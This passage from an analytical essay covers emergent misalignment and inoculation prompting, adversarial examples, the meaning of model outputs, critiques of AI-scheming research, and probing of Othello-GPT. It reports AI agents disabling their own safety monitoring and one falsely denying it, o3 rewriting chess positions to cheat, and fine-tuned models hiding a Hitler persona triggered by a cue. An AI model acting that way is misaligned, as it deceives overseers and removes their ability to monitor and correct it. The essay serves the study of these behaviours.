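2. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show similar broad misbehaviour either. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused such requests.
3. Another set of models learned from the same insecure answers, but in these examples the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. They too seemed well behaved.

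The third control is the most informative for judging models by their frame, because only the requests differed and the answers were identical. Betley and colleagues concluded that the resulting model depends on the intention the training examples imply. Providing code with a security flaw looks malicious when the user did not ask for the flaw, but helpful when a teacher requested it.

Other data have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects all became broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the coding experiment on models from four families, including Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, and alignment fell in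 all four. A developer who now fine-tunes a model on insecure code has good reason to expect misalignment, but that expectation comes from experience with earlier models. Betley and colleagues say their first results surprised even researchers in the field.

### One sentence added to the training examples

If the implied intention is what matters, changing how the training prompt describes the behaviour should change how the behaviour generalises. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by keeping the insecure-code examples but putting one sentence before each: "You are a malicious, evil assistant." After training, they removed the sentence and asked the usual questions. The broad misalignment had almost disappeared, although the model still wrote insecure code.

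In a harmless version of the experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added sentence, the model learned both habits. When they began each example with a sentence describing the model as always speaking Spanish, the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the sentence mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

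Tan and colleagues think the sentence works by making the training answers less surprising. With log loss, training pushes up the model's score for the next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives the first token of a Spanish answer a probability of 0.02, then 1 − p is 0.98. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, then 1 − p falls to 0.1, and training pushes the model much less towards speaking Spanish in general. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the principle as providing another explanation during training for the unwanted behaviour.

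The prompt's wording has to describe the behaviour. A sentence saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error prevented the broad misalignment, but a closely matched sentence that left out the errors did not. The results are still hard to predict in detail. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil. Tan and colleagues also found that a model became misaligned after fine-tuning on odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The sentence about a malicious assistant reduced this misalignment too, although few people reading those examples would have thought of malice.

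In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose good wordings before training. Their models learned from flawed examples, including programs written only to pass a visible test. The researchers measured how strongly each candidate sentence brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, then how much it helped when used in training. In four cases, the correlation between the two measurements ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, no sentence brought out the behaviour beforehand, so the method could not rank them, but some worked anyway. In another experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the sentence far less effective. According to a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the correlation is noisy enough to make it difficult to choose wordings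 in advance.

### Different seeds in a large model

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the added sentence often hides the problem instead of removing it. GPT-4.1 models that had learned insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction behaved well with no instruction, but gave many misaligned answers after being told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 models trained on the control with the teacher's request looked as safe under ordinary questions as Betley and colleagues had reported for their own models, but 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class.

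Another of their experiments is the closest recent counterpart to the 100 copies of BERT. They used 90 examples in which the assistant's answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, each innocent by itself, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. They mixed these examples, which shared an unusual answer format, with thousands of ordinary ones. To inoculate against the persona, the researchers added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts and trained ten models with different seeds. In nine, the persona almost never appeared without an instruction. They then asked these nine for their names, using the same unusual format, after the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" Some never answered "Hitler", and others did up to 90 per cent of the time.

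Underspecification therefore also affected larger models, but how much the runs differed depended on the wording of the inoculation sentence. With a different sentence, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only under instructions very close to the one used in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a related method. Instructions that negated the training cue often still triggered misbehaviour, and its strength varied widely between seeds.

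There is also evidence that training outcomes are more regular than they appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning, looking for a run with similar or lower training loss that was better aligned in general. They found no strong example. They also found that the starting model's internal activity on the test questions, before any narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Some of what seems unpredictable from the training examples may therefore already be determined by the starting model.

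### Whether inoculation rescues the argument

A defender of the argument can point out that only the frame changed in these experiments. Whether a model became broadly misaligned under ordinary questioning depended on one sentence that people wrote and anyone could easily read. This is some of the strongest evidence for premise 2, that people's choices shape behaviour. It also supports critics who look beyond the target, because the target answers were the same with and without the sentence.

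The experiments give much less support to premise 3, that people can examine the choices without reading the model's internals. People can read the sentence, but that does not tell them what effect it will have. Wichers and colleagues had to run the untrained model to rank their candidates, then train on each one to measure its effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in two sizes of Qwen2.5, instructions were more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if they produced internal activity like that of the training prompts. This similarity predicted the outcome better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation from one family of models, but it suggests why a person comparing two instructions by eye could misjudge their effects.

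Fine-tuning adds a further difficulty because one of the team's choices is the starting model, which is itself a black box. Someone could read all 6,000 coding examples and still not see what connects insecure code with praise for Nazis, because that connection is in the starting model.

Supporters of the strong reading could reply that the frame also includes the seed and the order of the examples. If every such detail were fixed and the software repeated its calculations exactly, training would give the same weights each time, so the frame would determine the model. But the argument is meant to let critics judge a model without studying it, and a frame this detailed would not let them do that. Nobody can tell from a seed of 17 that a model will confuse subjects with objects. The only known way to find out the behaviour from the complete list of details is to run the training and test the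 resulting model.

### Where a critic can predict

A critic can use the frame to firmly predict faults that no well-scoring model could avoid, such as the one in the health algorithm. The critic can also use a test score to estimate how often the model will be wrong on new cases from the training distribution, but not to predict which rare kinds of case it will get wrong.

Outside that distribution, a critic can often see that the examples leave a question open, and can sometimes name the possible answers, as with the coin and the end of the level. To choose between them, the critic must know how similar learners have behaved or test the model itself. If earlier runs all behaved the same way, as in CoinRun, the critic can reasonably expect the next run to do the same. If their results varied widely, as on the swapped sentences, the frame supports at most a range, and no one should quote one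 model's rate as a property of the setup.

Knowing the training setup still helps a critic decide where to test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. Because the researchers knew what was in the recipes, they also asked about the sea. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. An auditor who had seen only the standard results would have had no reason to test prompts about fish.

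## Whose standard decides that a model is wrong

In most of the tests described so far, researchers graded models by labels or rules that few people would dispute. When a network does something nobody expected, people can disagree about the standard itself.

### When two cases are of the same type

Dreyfus, who asked what makes two cases the same type, points out that an unexpected answer can be described in two ways. The network may have failed to generalise, or it may have used a different definition of "type" all along, which only the new case revealed. The network in the tank story can be described as either a failed tank detector or a working shadow detector, and Dreyfus grants that detecting shadows is just as legitimate as detecting tanks.

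The training examples fit both descriptions, so they cannot show which one is right. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about science, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) applies it to neural networks. Goodman invented the word "grue", which means green before a certain future date and blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds found after that date. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they are used to classifying things that way. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had given people a sense of similarity that served their ancestors well; this reply does not extend to neural networks, which have no such ancestry.

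Dreyfus gives the example of a system that treats mirror images of one object as different, but treats any two objects with some red on them as similar. He says people would call it stupid because it could not learn their generalisations. They would be judging it by a human standard, and a system that fails that standard might still predict very well.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

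Adversarial examples show that this can happen. They are inputs someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model answer wrongly. In a famous case, a change too small for people to see led a network to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers assumed such errors came from accidental noise in the training data.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the errors come from patterns that really do help to identify things. They call these patterns features, although the patterns are in the images and not in the network's internal activity. Take a task with two categories, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, and let f(x) be a number that measures how strongly a pattern appears in image x, scaled so that it averages zero. The pattern is useful if

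E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that it tends to go with the correct label. It is robust if it still does so after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A pattern can pass the first test and fail the second. To find out whether networks rely on such brittle patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a strange training set:

1. They trained an ordinary network on ordinary photographs.
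2. For each training photograph, they picked a target category. A picture of a dog might get the target "cat".
3. They altered the picture slightly until the network classified it as a cat. People would still see a dog.
4. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and added it to the new set.
5. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

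The researchers picked the target labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog might be labeled a "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes in the second version would call dogs cats and do worse on the test than random guessing.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
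|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, targets chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated that part of the experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained something found in ordinary pictures of cats, and the first network was responding to it when it called an altered dog a cat.

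Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct labels, so it doesn't favor a dog's tail over a pattern invisible to people that predicts the label equally well. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. The network's label for the altered dog picture counts as an error because people chose a notion of similarity under which the altered picture and the original are the same.

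Developers can build that notion into the objective. In adversarial training, the program alters each training image in the most damaging way allowed before it computes the loss. When Crawford and colleagues did this, accuracy on slightly altered images rose from 3.7 to 83.2 per cent. But accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.1 to 87.8 per cent, so the adversarially trained network is worse by the original objective.

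Other adversarial examples look more like plain faults. Crawford and colleagues compared the network under attack with four others that differed only in their random seed. An altered image that also misleads the other four probably exploits a pattern in the data, but they call it a bug if it misleads only its target. With alterations of up to 3 steps on a brightness scale of 255, about 40 per cent of the successful attacks hardly affected the other networks. At 8 steps, that share fell to 0.2 per cent.

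Crawford and colleagues also made alterations designed to mislead one network but not the others. Networks trained on the resulting images scored 11.3 and 7.8 per cent on ordinary photographs, about the same as guessing, so these alterations contained almost nothing useful for classifying such photographs.

### Signals and artefacts

A pattern that predicts the label "cat" may not be a property of cats. Buckner argues that the debate has overlooked artefacts, which are neither random noise nor part of what people want to observe. In his simplest example, lens flare, the bright rings in a photograph show where the sun was and how strong it was, but the scene contained no rings, and their appearance depends on the lens. He suggests that a network's processing could also produce patterns that are useful in this way.

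A pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many animals have an extra kind of colour receptor, so a bird's plumage that looks dull to people may look vivid to its mate. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Photographers usually try to avoid lens flare, but the director J.J. Abrams put hundreds of flares into a *Star Trek* film because he wanted the future to look bright.

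Buckner adds that for most adversarial images there is no fact about what they show, because people made them only to get networks and human viewers to disagree. This seems right for meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels. It is less convincing for the altered dog image, which began as a photograph of a real animal.

He proposes checking whether a pattern appears under several different methods, and whether acting on it changes anything in the world. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran something close to the first check in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one set of images with only brittle patterns and another with only robust ones, then trained different kinds of model on each. The table gives each model's accuracy as a share of what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

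| Training images | Trained to predict labels | Trained to restore noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patterns only | 88% | 86% |
| Brittle patterns only | 65% | 14% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the brittle patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They extracted both the brittle and the robust patterns from networks trained to predict labels. This gave that training method an advantage, but the robust patterns still carried over well. The result should worry a biologist who hopes to learn from a network what distinguishes two species, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to sort holiday photographs.

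### What a credit score means

Whether "cat" is the wrong answer depends on what the network's "cat" means. Cappelen and Dever (2021) explore this question in *Making AI Intelligible* with an imaginary mortgage applicant called Lucie. A neural network called SmartCredit scores her 550 out of 1,000, and her bank turns her down. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections, but this does not answer her question.

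Cappelen and Dever think the bank is looking in the wrong place. They defend externalism, the view that meaning depends at least partly on relations to things outside the speaker or system. Similarly, a banknote's value comes from how people use money, so nobody could discover it by studying the note's threads. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a well-known externalist account of names. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman, other people pick up the name and pass it on, and eventually a stranger can use it to refer to Feynman while knowing hardly anything about him.

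SmartCredit never took part in a naming, so Cappelen and Dever look for a counterpart in its training. People labelled past borrowers as high or low risk, and SmartCredit learned from those labels. On their account, this history makes an output mean "high risk". If they are right, the frame not only shapes a model's verdicts but also gives them their meaning, which a critic could not find by reading the weights. Cappelen and Dever admit that this does not explain to Lucie why she scored 550.

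A model's verdict could get its meaning from the model's training history, from what the designers intended, or from how other people use it. These can conflict. Suppose the designers of a spam filter want to block unsolicited mail, the training labels record which messages users reported, and a security team uses the filter to look for fraud. The filter marks a newsletter as spam because many subscribers report it when they lose interest. This verdict is right by the training history but wrong by the designers' intention, and the security team would call it a false alarm.

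### Difficulties for the training account

Mistakes in the labels cause the same conflict within a single training set. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who marks three people as high risk although they repaid their loans. The output could then mean "high risk", as Pat intended, or "high risk or one of those three people", which matches the labels. If Pat also invents some borrowers to enlarge the data, there are no repayment records to check their labels against, and the output might mean only "the kind of person Pat considers risky".

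The choice of loss function may also affect which property best fits a network's outputs. Suppose a borrower defaults after the model gave default a probability of 1 in 100. If the probability had been 1 in 1,000, the squared error would have been less than 2 per cent higher, but the log loss would have been 50 per cent higher. Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank where bitcoin speculators are especially hard to predict. The best fit there might be "high risk" under squared error and "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" under log loss.

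They settle such cases by choosing the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge. Which interpretation does so depends on how many speculators apply and whether the bank will lend to them, so identical copies of a network could mean different things at two banks. The way a network is used then determines much of what its training history was supposed to determine.

It is harder to decide whose standard applies when a model keeps learning. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that adjusts its categories after training until it often disagrees with its original labels. It might have become better than its trainers at finding cancer, or found a medically sounder category than "cancer". It might also be tracking blood chemistry that interests no one. Doctors would call it broken only in the last case, but the original training is the same in all three. Cappelen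 and Dever think some such questions have no answer yet, and that people will settle them by deciding how to talk about these systems.

One could also treat an output as evidence without assigning it a meaning. If a light usually comes on when a camera faces a stop sign, a driver can rely on it without asking what the light means. Cappelen and Dever reply that training shows only that some complicated property distinguishes the two sets of training pictures. A stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it can lack that property, so they doubt that anyone is entitled to call the detector reliable. They do not regard this objection as conclusive, and it isn't, because engineers can measure how often the light and the signs occur together on the roads where people will drive. Underspecification is a good reason to test on those roads, but the test does not require a theory of meaning.

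### Wrong for a purpose, or by the model's own standard

A critic who knows the purpose and the facts can say that a verdict is wrong for that purpose, but to say that it is wrong by the model's own standard, the critic must also establish what that standard is. The obvious candidate is the training objective. By that standard, the health algorithm trained to predict costs made no mistake when it gave a low score to a sick patient who went on to cost little.

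The bugs that Crawford and colleagues found come closest to being errors by a network's own standard. During training, the program randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured pictures but kept their labels, so that the network would learn to ignore such changes. When Crawford and colleagues made the same changes to images designed to mislead only one network, that network returned to the correct label about 86 per cent of the time, which means its answers were inconsistent. But even this standard came from the assumptions built around the network, because people had decided that a flipped picture of a dog should still be labelled a dog.

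Grading a model needs only the first kind of error, so the argument can leave open whether models mean anything. It still has to say whose purpose it uses. Suppose a bank earns $5,000 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses $50,000 on one that the borrower does not. If p is the chance of default, lending is worthwhile only when

5,000(1 − p) > 50,000p

which means when p is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The bank should refuse applicants with a 10 per cent chance of default, although nine in ten of them would repay. Every one of these refusals is correct by the bank's standard. If Lucie is one of the nine, she has good reason to call hers a mistake, and a more accurate account of the network's workings would not settle which of them is right.

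### Lessons from research on apes

Psychological words make the second kind of error harder to avoid. Saying that a model deceived its users implies that it had a purpose of its own. Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers or users would not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and take the danger of scheming seriously.

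A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This impressed her trainers, but they recorded such moments without counting her meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. A simpler explanation was that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

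Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The model followed its instructions correctly even though it failed the quiz. The experiment could not rule out that models tend to do as they are told.

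In another study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues agree that this was cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves.

They suggest a control for experiments in which a model receives conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers just as much over dessert, its wavering over shutdown is not particular evidence that it wants to survive. They also object to the word "pretending", which appears 137 times in one paper. They argue that a model can take on many roles, and that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly does not reveal criminal desires by doing so.

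These criticisms count most against claims about how often models scheme and why. A single clear case shows that a model can do something harmful, even without a control group. The comparison with an actor is also limited, because an agent with access to real computers can cause actual harm whatever part it is playing, unlike an actor on stage.

Other writers, though not directly answering Summerfield and colleagues, warn of the opposite mistake. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes a "mimicry trap", in which people admit that a performance looks intelligent and then dismiss it as imitation. One of his examples is how eighteenth-century readers received the Black poet Phillis Wheatley. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* notes that scientists long avoided explaining animal behaviour by mental states, partly for the sake of rigour, and later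 found complex cognition in crows, octopuses and honey bees. Animal researchers have therefore made both mistakes, and their history gives no reason to assume either answer about AI. Researchers can still say beforehand which observations would favour each explanation.

### Two incidents in October 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026), the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

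The agents' actions were wrong for OpenAI's purposes, and seeing that requires no theory of the agents' minds. Calling the behaviour "over-persistence" goes further because it attributes to the agents the aim of finishing their tasks, just as "scheming" would attribute a hidden aim to them. The warnings from Summerfield and colleagues therefore apply to the reassuring description as much as to the alarming one. Two cases are also too few to show how often this happens, but the instructions were routine, so the complaint that researchers wrote a story to provoke bad behaviour is weaker here.

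The two descriptions lead to different predictions. If the agents were merely too persistent, they should weaken monitoring mainly when it gets in the way of the task, and they should change a harmless setting that blocks them just as readily. Agents trying to escape oversight might weaken monitoring even when doing so did not help with the task. The false denial is ambiguous by itself, since language models also make false statements about things unrelated to oversight. It would be stronger evidence of an attempt to escape oversight if the agents misreported changes to monitoring much more often than other steps in their work.

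Dreyfus's question about "type" also applies to permission. The agents may have failed to learn what counts as permission, or they may have learned a broader type than OpenAI intended that fitted their training examples equally well. If they learned a broader type, the same fault should appear in tasks unrelated to monitoring. Testers could look for it by giving the agents equally routine instructions near other limits, such as a spending cap or a rule against deleting files.

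## Whether researchers find their own concepts inside a model

OpenAI could also look inside its agents for a concept of permission. Researchers would record the network's activity while an agent handled permitted and forbidden actions, then search for a pattern that separates the two. But they would first have to decide which actions counted as permitted, and a method that searches for a named concept may find the researchers' version of it even when the model uses a different one. People who examine a model choose a task, labels and a vocabulary, just as its makers did, so critics can examine those choices too.

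### Reading a property with a probe

To look for a concept inside a model, researchers usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the other model's internal activity. Suppose they want to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. They take thousands of sentences in which linguists have labelled each word's part of speech, run them through the model, and record its activity at each word as a list of numbers, h. They then train the probe to predict the labels from h, without changing the language model, and test the probe on new sentences. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network.

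An accurate probe does not by itself show that the language model represents parts of speech, because the probe has also learned from the linguists' labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if h preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. For instance, the probe might identify the word from h and memorise that "table" is usually a noun.

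To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave it a second, meaningless job. They assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, so that "dog" always had one arbitrary label and "ran" another. No language model could have learned these labels from text. The probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

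selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large non-linear one was nearly as accurate on nonsense labels. A harder task is to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. On that task, a non-linear probe scored 92.3 per cent on the real grammar and 93.0 per cent on an invented one.

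Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the language model. Probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the linear probe was more selective on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell words apart, which helps a probe memorise.

Other researchers have objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task removes ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets the same random label every time. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes reading from an untrained network did much worse on the random labels, so a control score depends on the network as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore a rough guide, though Barez and colleagues still present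 it as a standard check in their 2026 survey.

Even a very selective probe may detect information that the model never uses, or translate the model's own concept into the researchers' terms. The best-known example of this translation involves a board game.

### Black and white in Othello-GPT

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its tokens were the 60 squares where players can place discs. They did not give it the rules or show it a board.

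After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of the squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong about as few as 1.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on an untrained network, so much of their accuracy must have come from what the network had learned in training. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the state of the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

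To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activity in small steps until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a white disc turned black. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves per case, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

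### Mine and yours

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda believed that networks mostly store concepts linearly, and he suspected that anyone who really understood the network would not have needed techniques as powerful as these. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes a unit in the network that responded, on one player's turns, to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another. On the other player's turns, it responded to the same two squares with the colours reversed.

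Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and the same rules apply to both. If every disc on the board changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's. Nanda realised that the network could record whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black.

The four possible cases show why linear probes for colour failed. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

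| About to move | p | Disc | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | Black | 1 |
| White | −1 | Black | −1 |
| Black | 1 | White | −1 |
| White | −1 | White | 1 |

The disc is black when m and p are equal, and white when exactly one of them is 1. This is the same pattern as "spam if exactly one fact holds", which neither a single threshold unit nor a linear probe that reads m and p can represent. A non-linear probe can check whether m and p are equal, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do this.

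*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared two ways of labelling the squares on the board. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly. With "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes reached 75.0 per cent and non-linear probes 98.7 per cent. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner just by adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the activity at each layer. The model then averaged 0.10 errors per case, slightly fewer than with the original, more complicated edit.

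The probe for black and white had found real information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black". But the researchers were wrong about how the network stored the board, and this made the network look harder to understand than it was. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the non-linear probe was computing colours from an underlying linear code, while Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, had expected the code itself to be non-linear.

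The successful edits by Li and colleagues had not revealed the mistake. The researchers calculated a new adjustment for every position, so the edits could work whether the network stored a disc's colour or whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. Adding the same vector in every position is a stricter test. If the network stored colours, a vector that turned a disc black on Black's turn should also turn it black on White's turn. In Othello-GPT, the vector gives the disc to the player about to move.

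A critic could have predicted the better labels from the frame alone, by noticing that one network had to predict both players' moves under symmetrical rules. Li and colleagues knew this, but they labelled the squares as a person looking at the board would. Nanda saw the relevance of the symmetry only after examining the network. In this case, the frame and the network's internals supported the same answer, which was much easier to see by examining both.

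Later work supports the correction. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear representation of own and opposing discs, even in a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy at matching their moves to board positions without supervision.

The new labels do not explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to compute the board before the legal moves. But from about the thirtieth move, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest it may use shortcuts late in the game, when more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both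 the board and the shortcuts.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Sometimes researchers fail to find a concept because the model does not have it. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a model that had learned to predict the paths of planets. Its predictions were very accurate, so it might have been using Newton's law of gravitation, under which two bodies with masses M and m at a distance r attract each other with a force

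F = GMm/r²

where G is a constant. But an accurate prediction does not require the law. Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows the shape of an orbit can continue it without ever thinking about forces.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how the model extrapolated from a little information about a new task. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have had an inductive bias towards the correct forces. It did not, and a program that searched for a formula to fit its force predictions produced a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted in a model about the size of GPT-2, even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and tries to explain it by the architecture's inductive biases.

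The nonsensical formula suggests that the model had learned something that works for orbits but isn't a translation of Newton's theory. A defender of the model could object that force is also a human concept, so Vafa and colleagues repeated the mistake of looking for black and white. Physicists often describe the same motions using energy instead. But a model that had learned an equivalent theory in terms of energy would have had a good basis for learning forces, just as "mine" and "yours" let a probe recover the colours. Vafa and colleagues ask what the model's inductive bias is towards, if not a known model of reality. That is harder to test because researchers don't have a named concept to look for.

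### Concepts that have no name yet

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi thinks researchers should expect such cases. In *Beyond Human* (2020), she discusses AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned Go entirely by playing against itself. She argues that deep learning forms abstractions for which people currently have no adequate mental representations, so explaining these systems is a problem of communicating between incommensurable ways of representing the world.

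Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, share the diagnosis but are more hopeful about communication. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and they warn that researchers want to find human-like ones. In 2017, OpenAI found a network unit whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well, and which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word for what the unit responds to, because a familiar word encourages people to assume that the rest of its meaning also fits.

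Researchers' best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In 2023, Schut and colleagues developed a way to find concepts in AlphaZero, a program that had become stronger than any person by playing against itself. They looked for concepts that were new to human players but could be taught. Four grandmasters, who had each won a world championship title, then studied AlphaZero's play and got better at solving positions that illustrated the concepts.

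This result makes complete incommensurability unlikely, at least in chess. But Schut and colleagues chose players with the best chance of understanding AlphaZero, so the result is little evidence about ordinary players or about concepts that are harder to teach. It also does not establish that a grandmaster learns the same concept AlphaZero has, because two players can find the same moves for different reasons. Still, the test did not depend on anyone describing the concept correctly in English, so it is less vulnerable to a badly chosen label than the search for a sentiment neuron.

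Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words that both people and language models can use. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, which summarises this and later work, describes how researchers freeze a language model, add one new word to its vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents that word. In one experiment, they trained the word on very short answers, and the model then produced a single terse sentence when asked for an answer of the kind the word named.

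They then asked the model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and added "Give me a lack answer", the model replied with a few clipped phrases. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. The word also had some of this effect on a larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works for the models but seems wrong to people.

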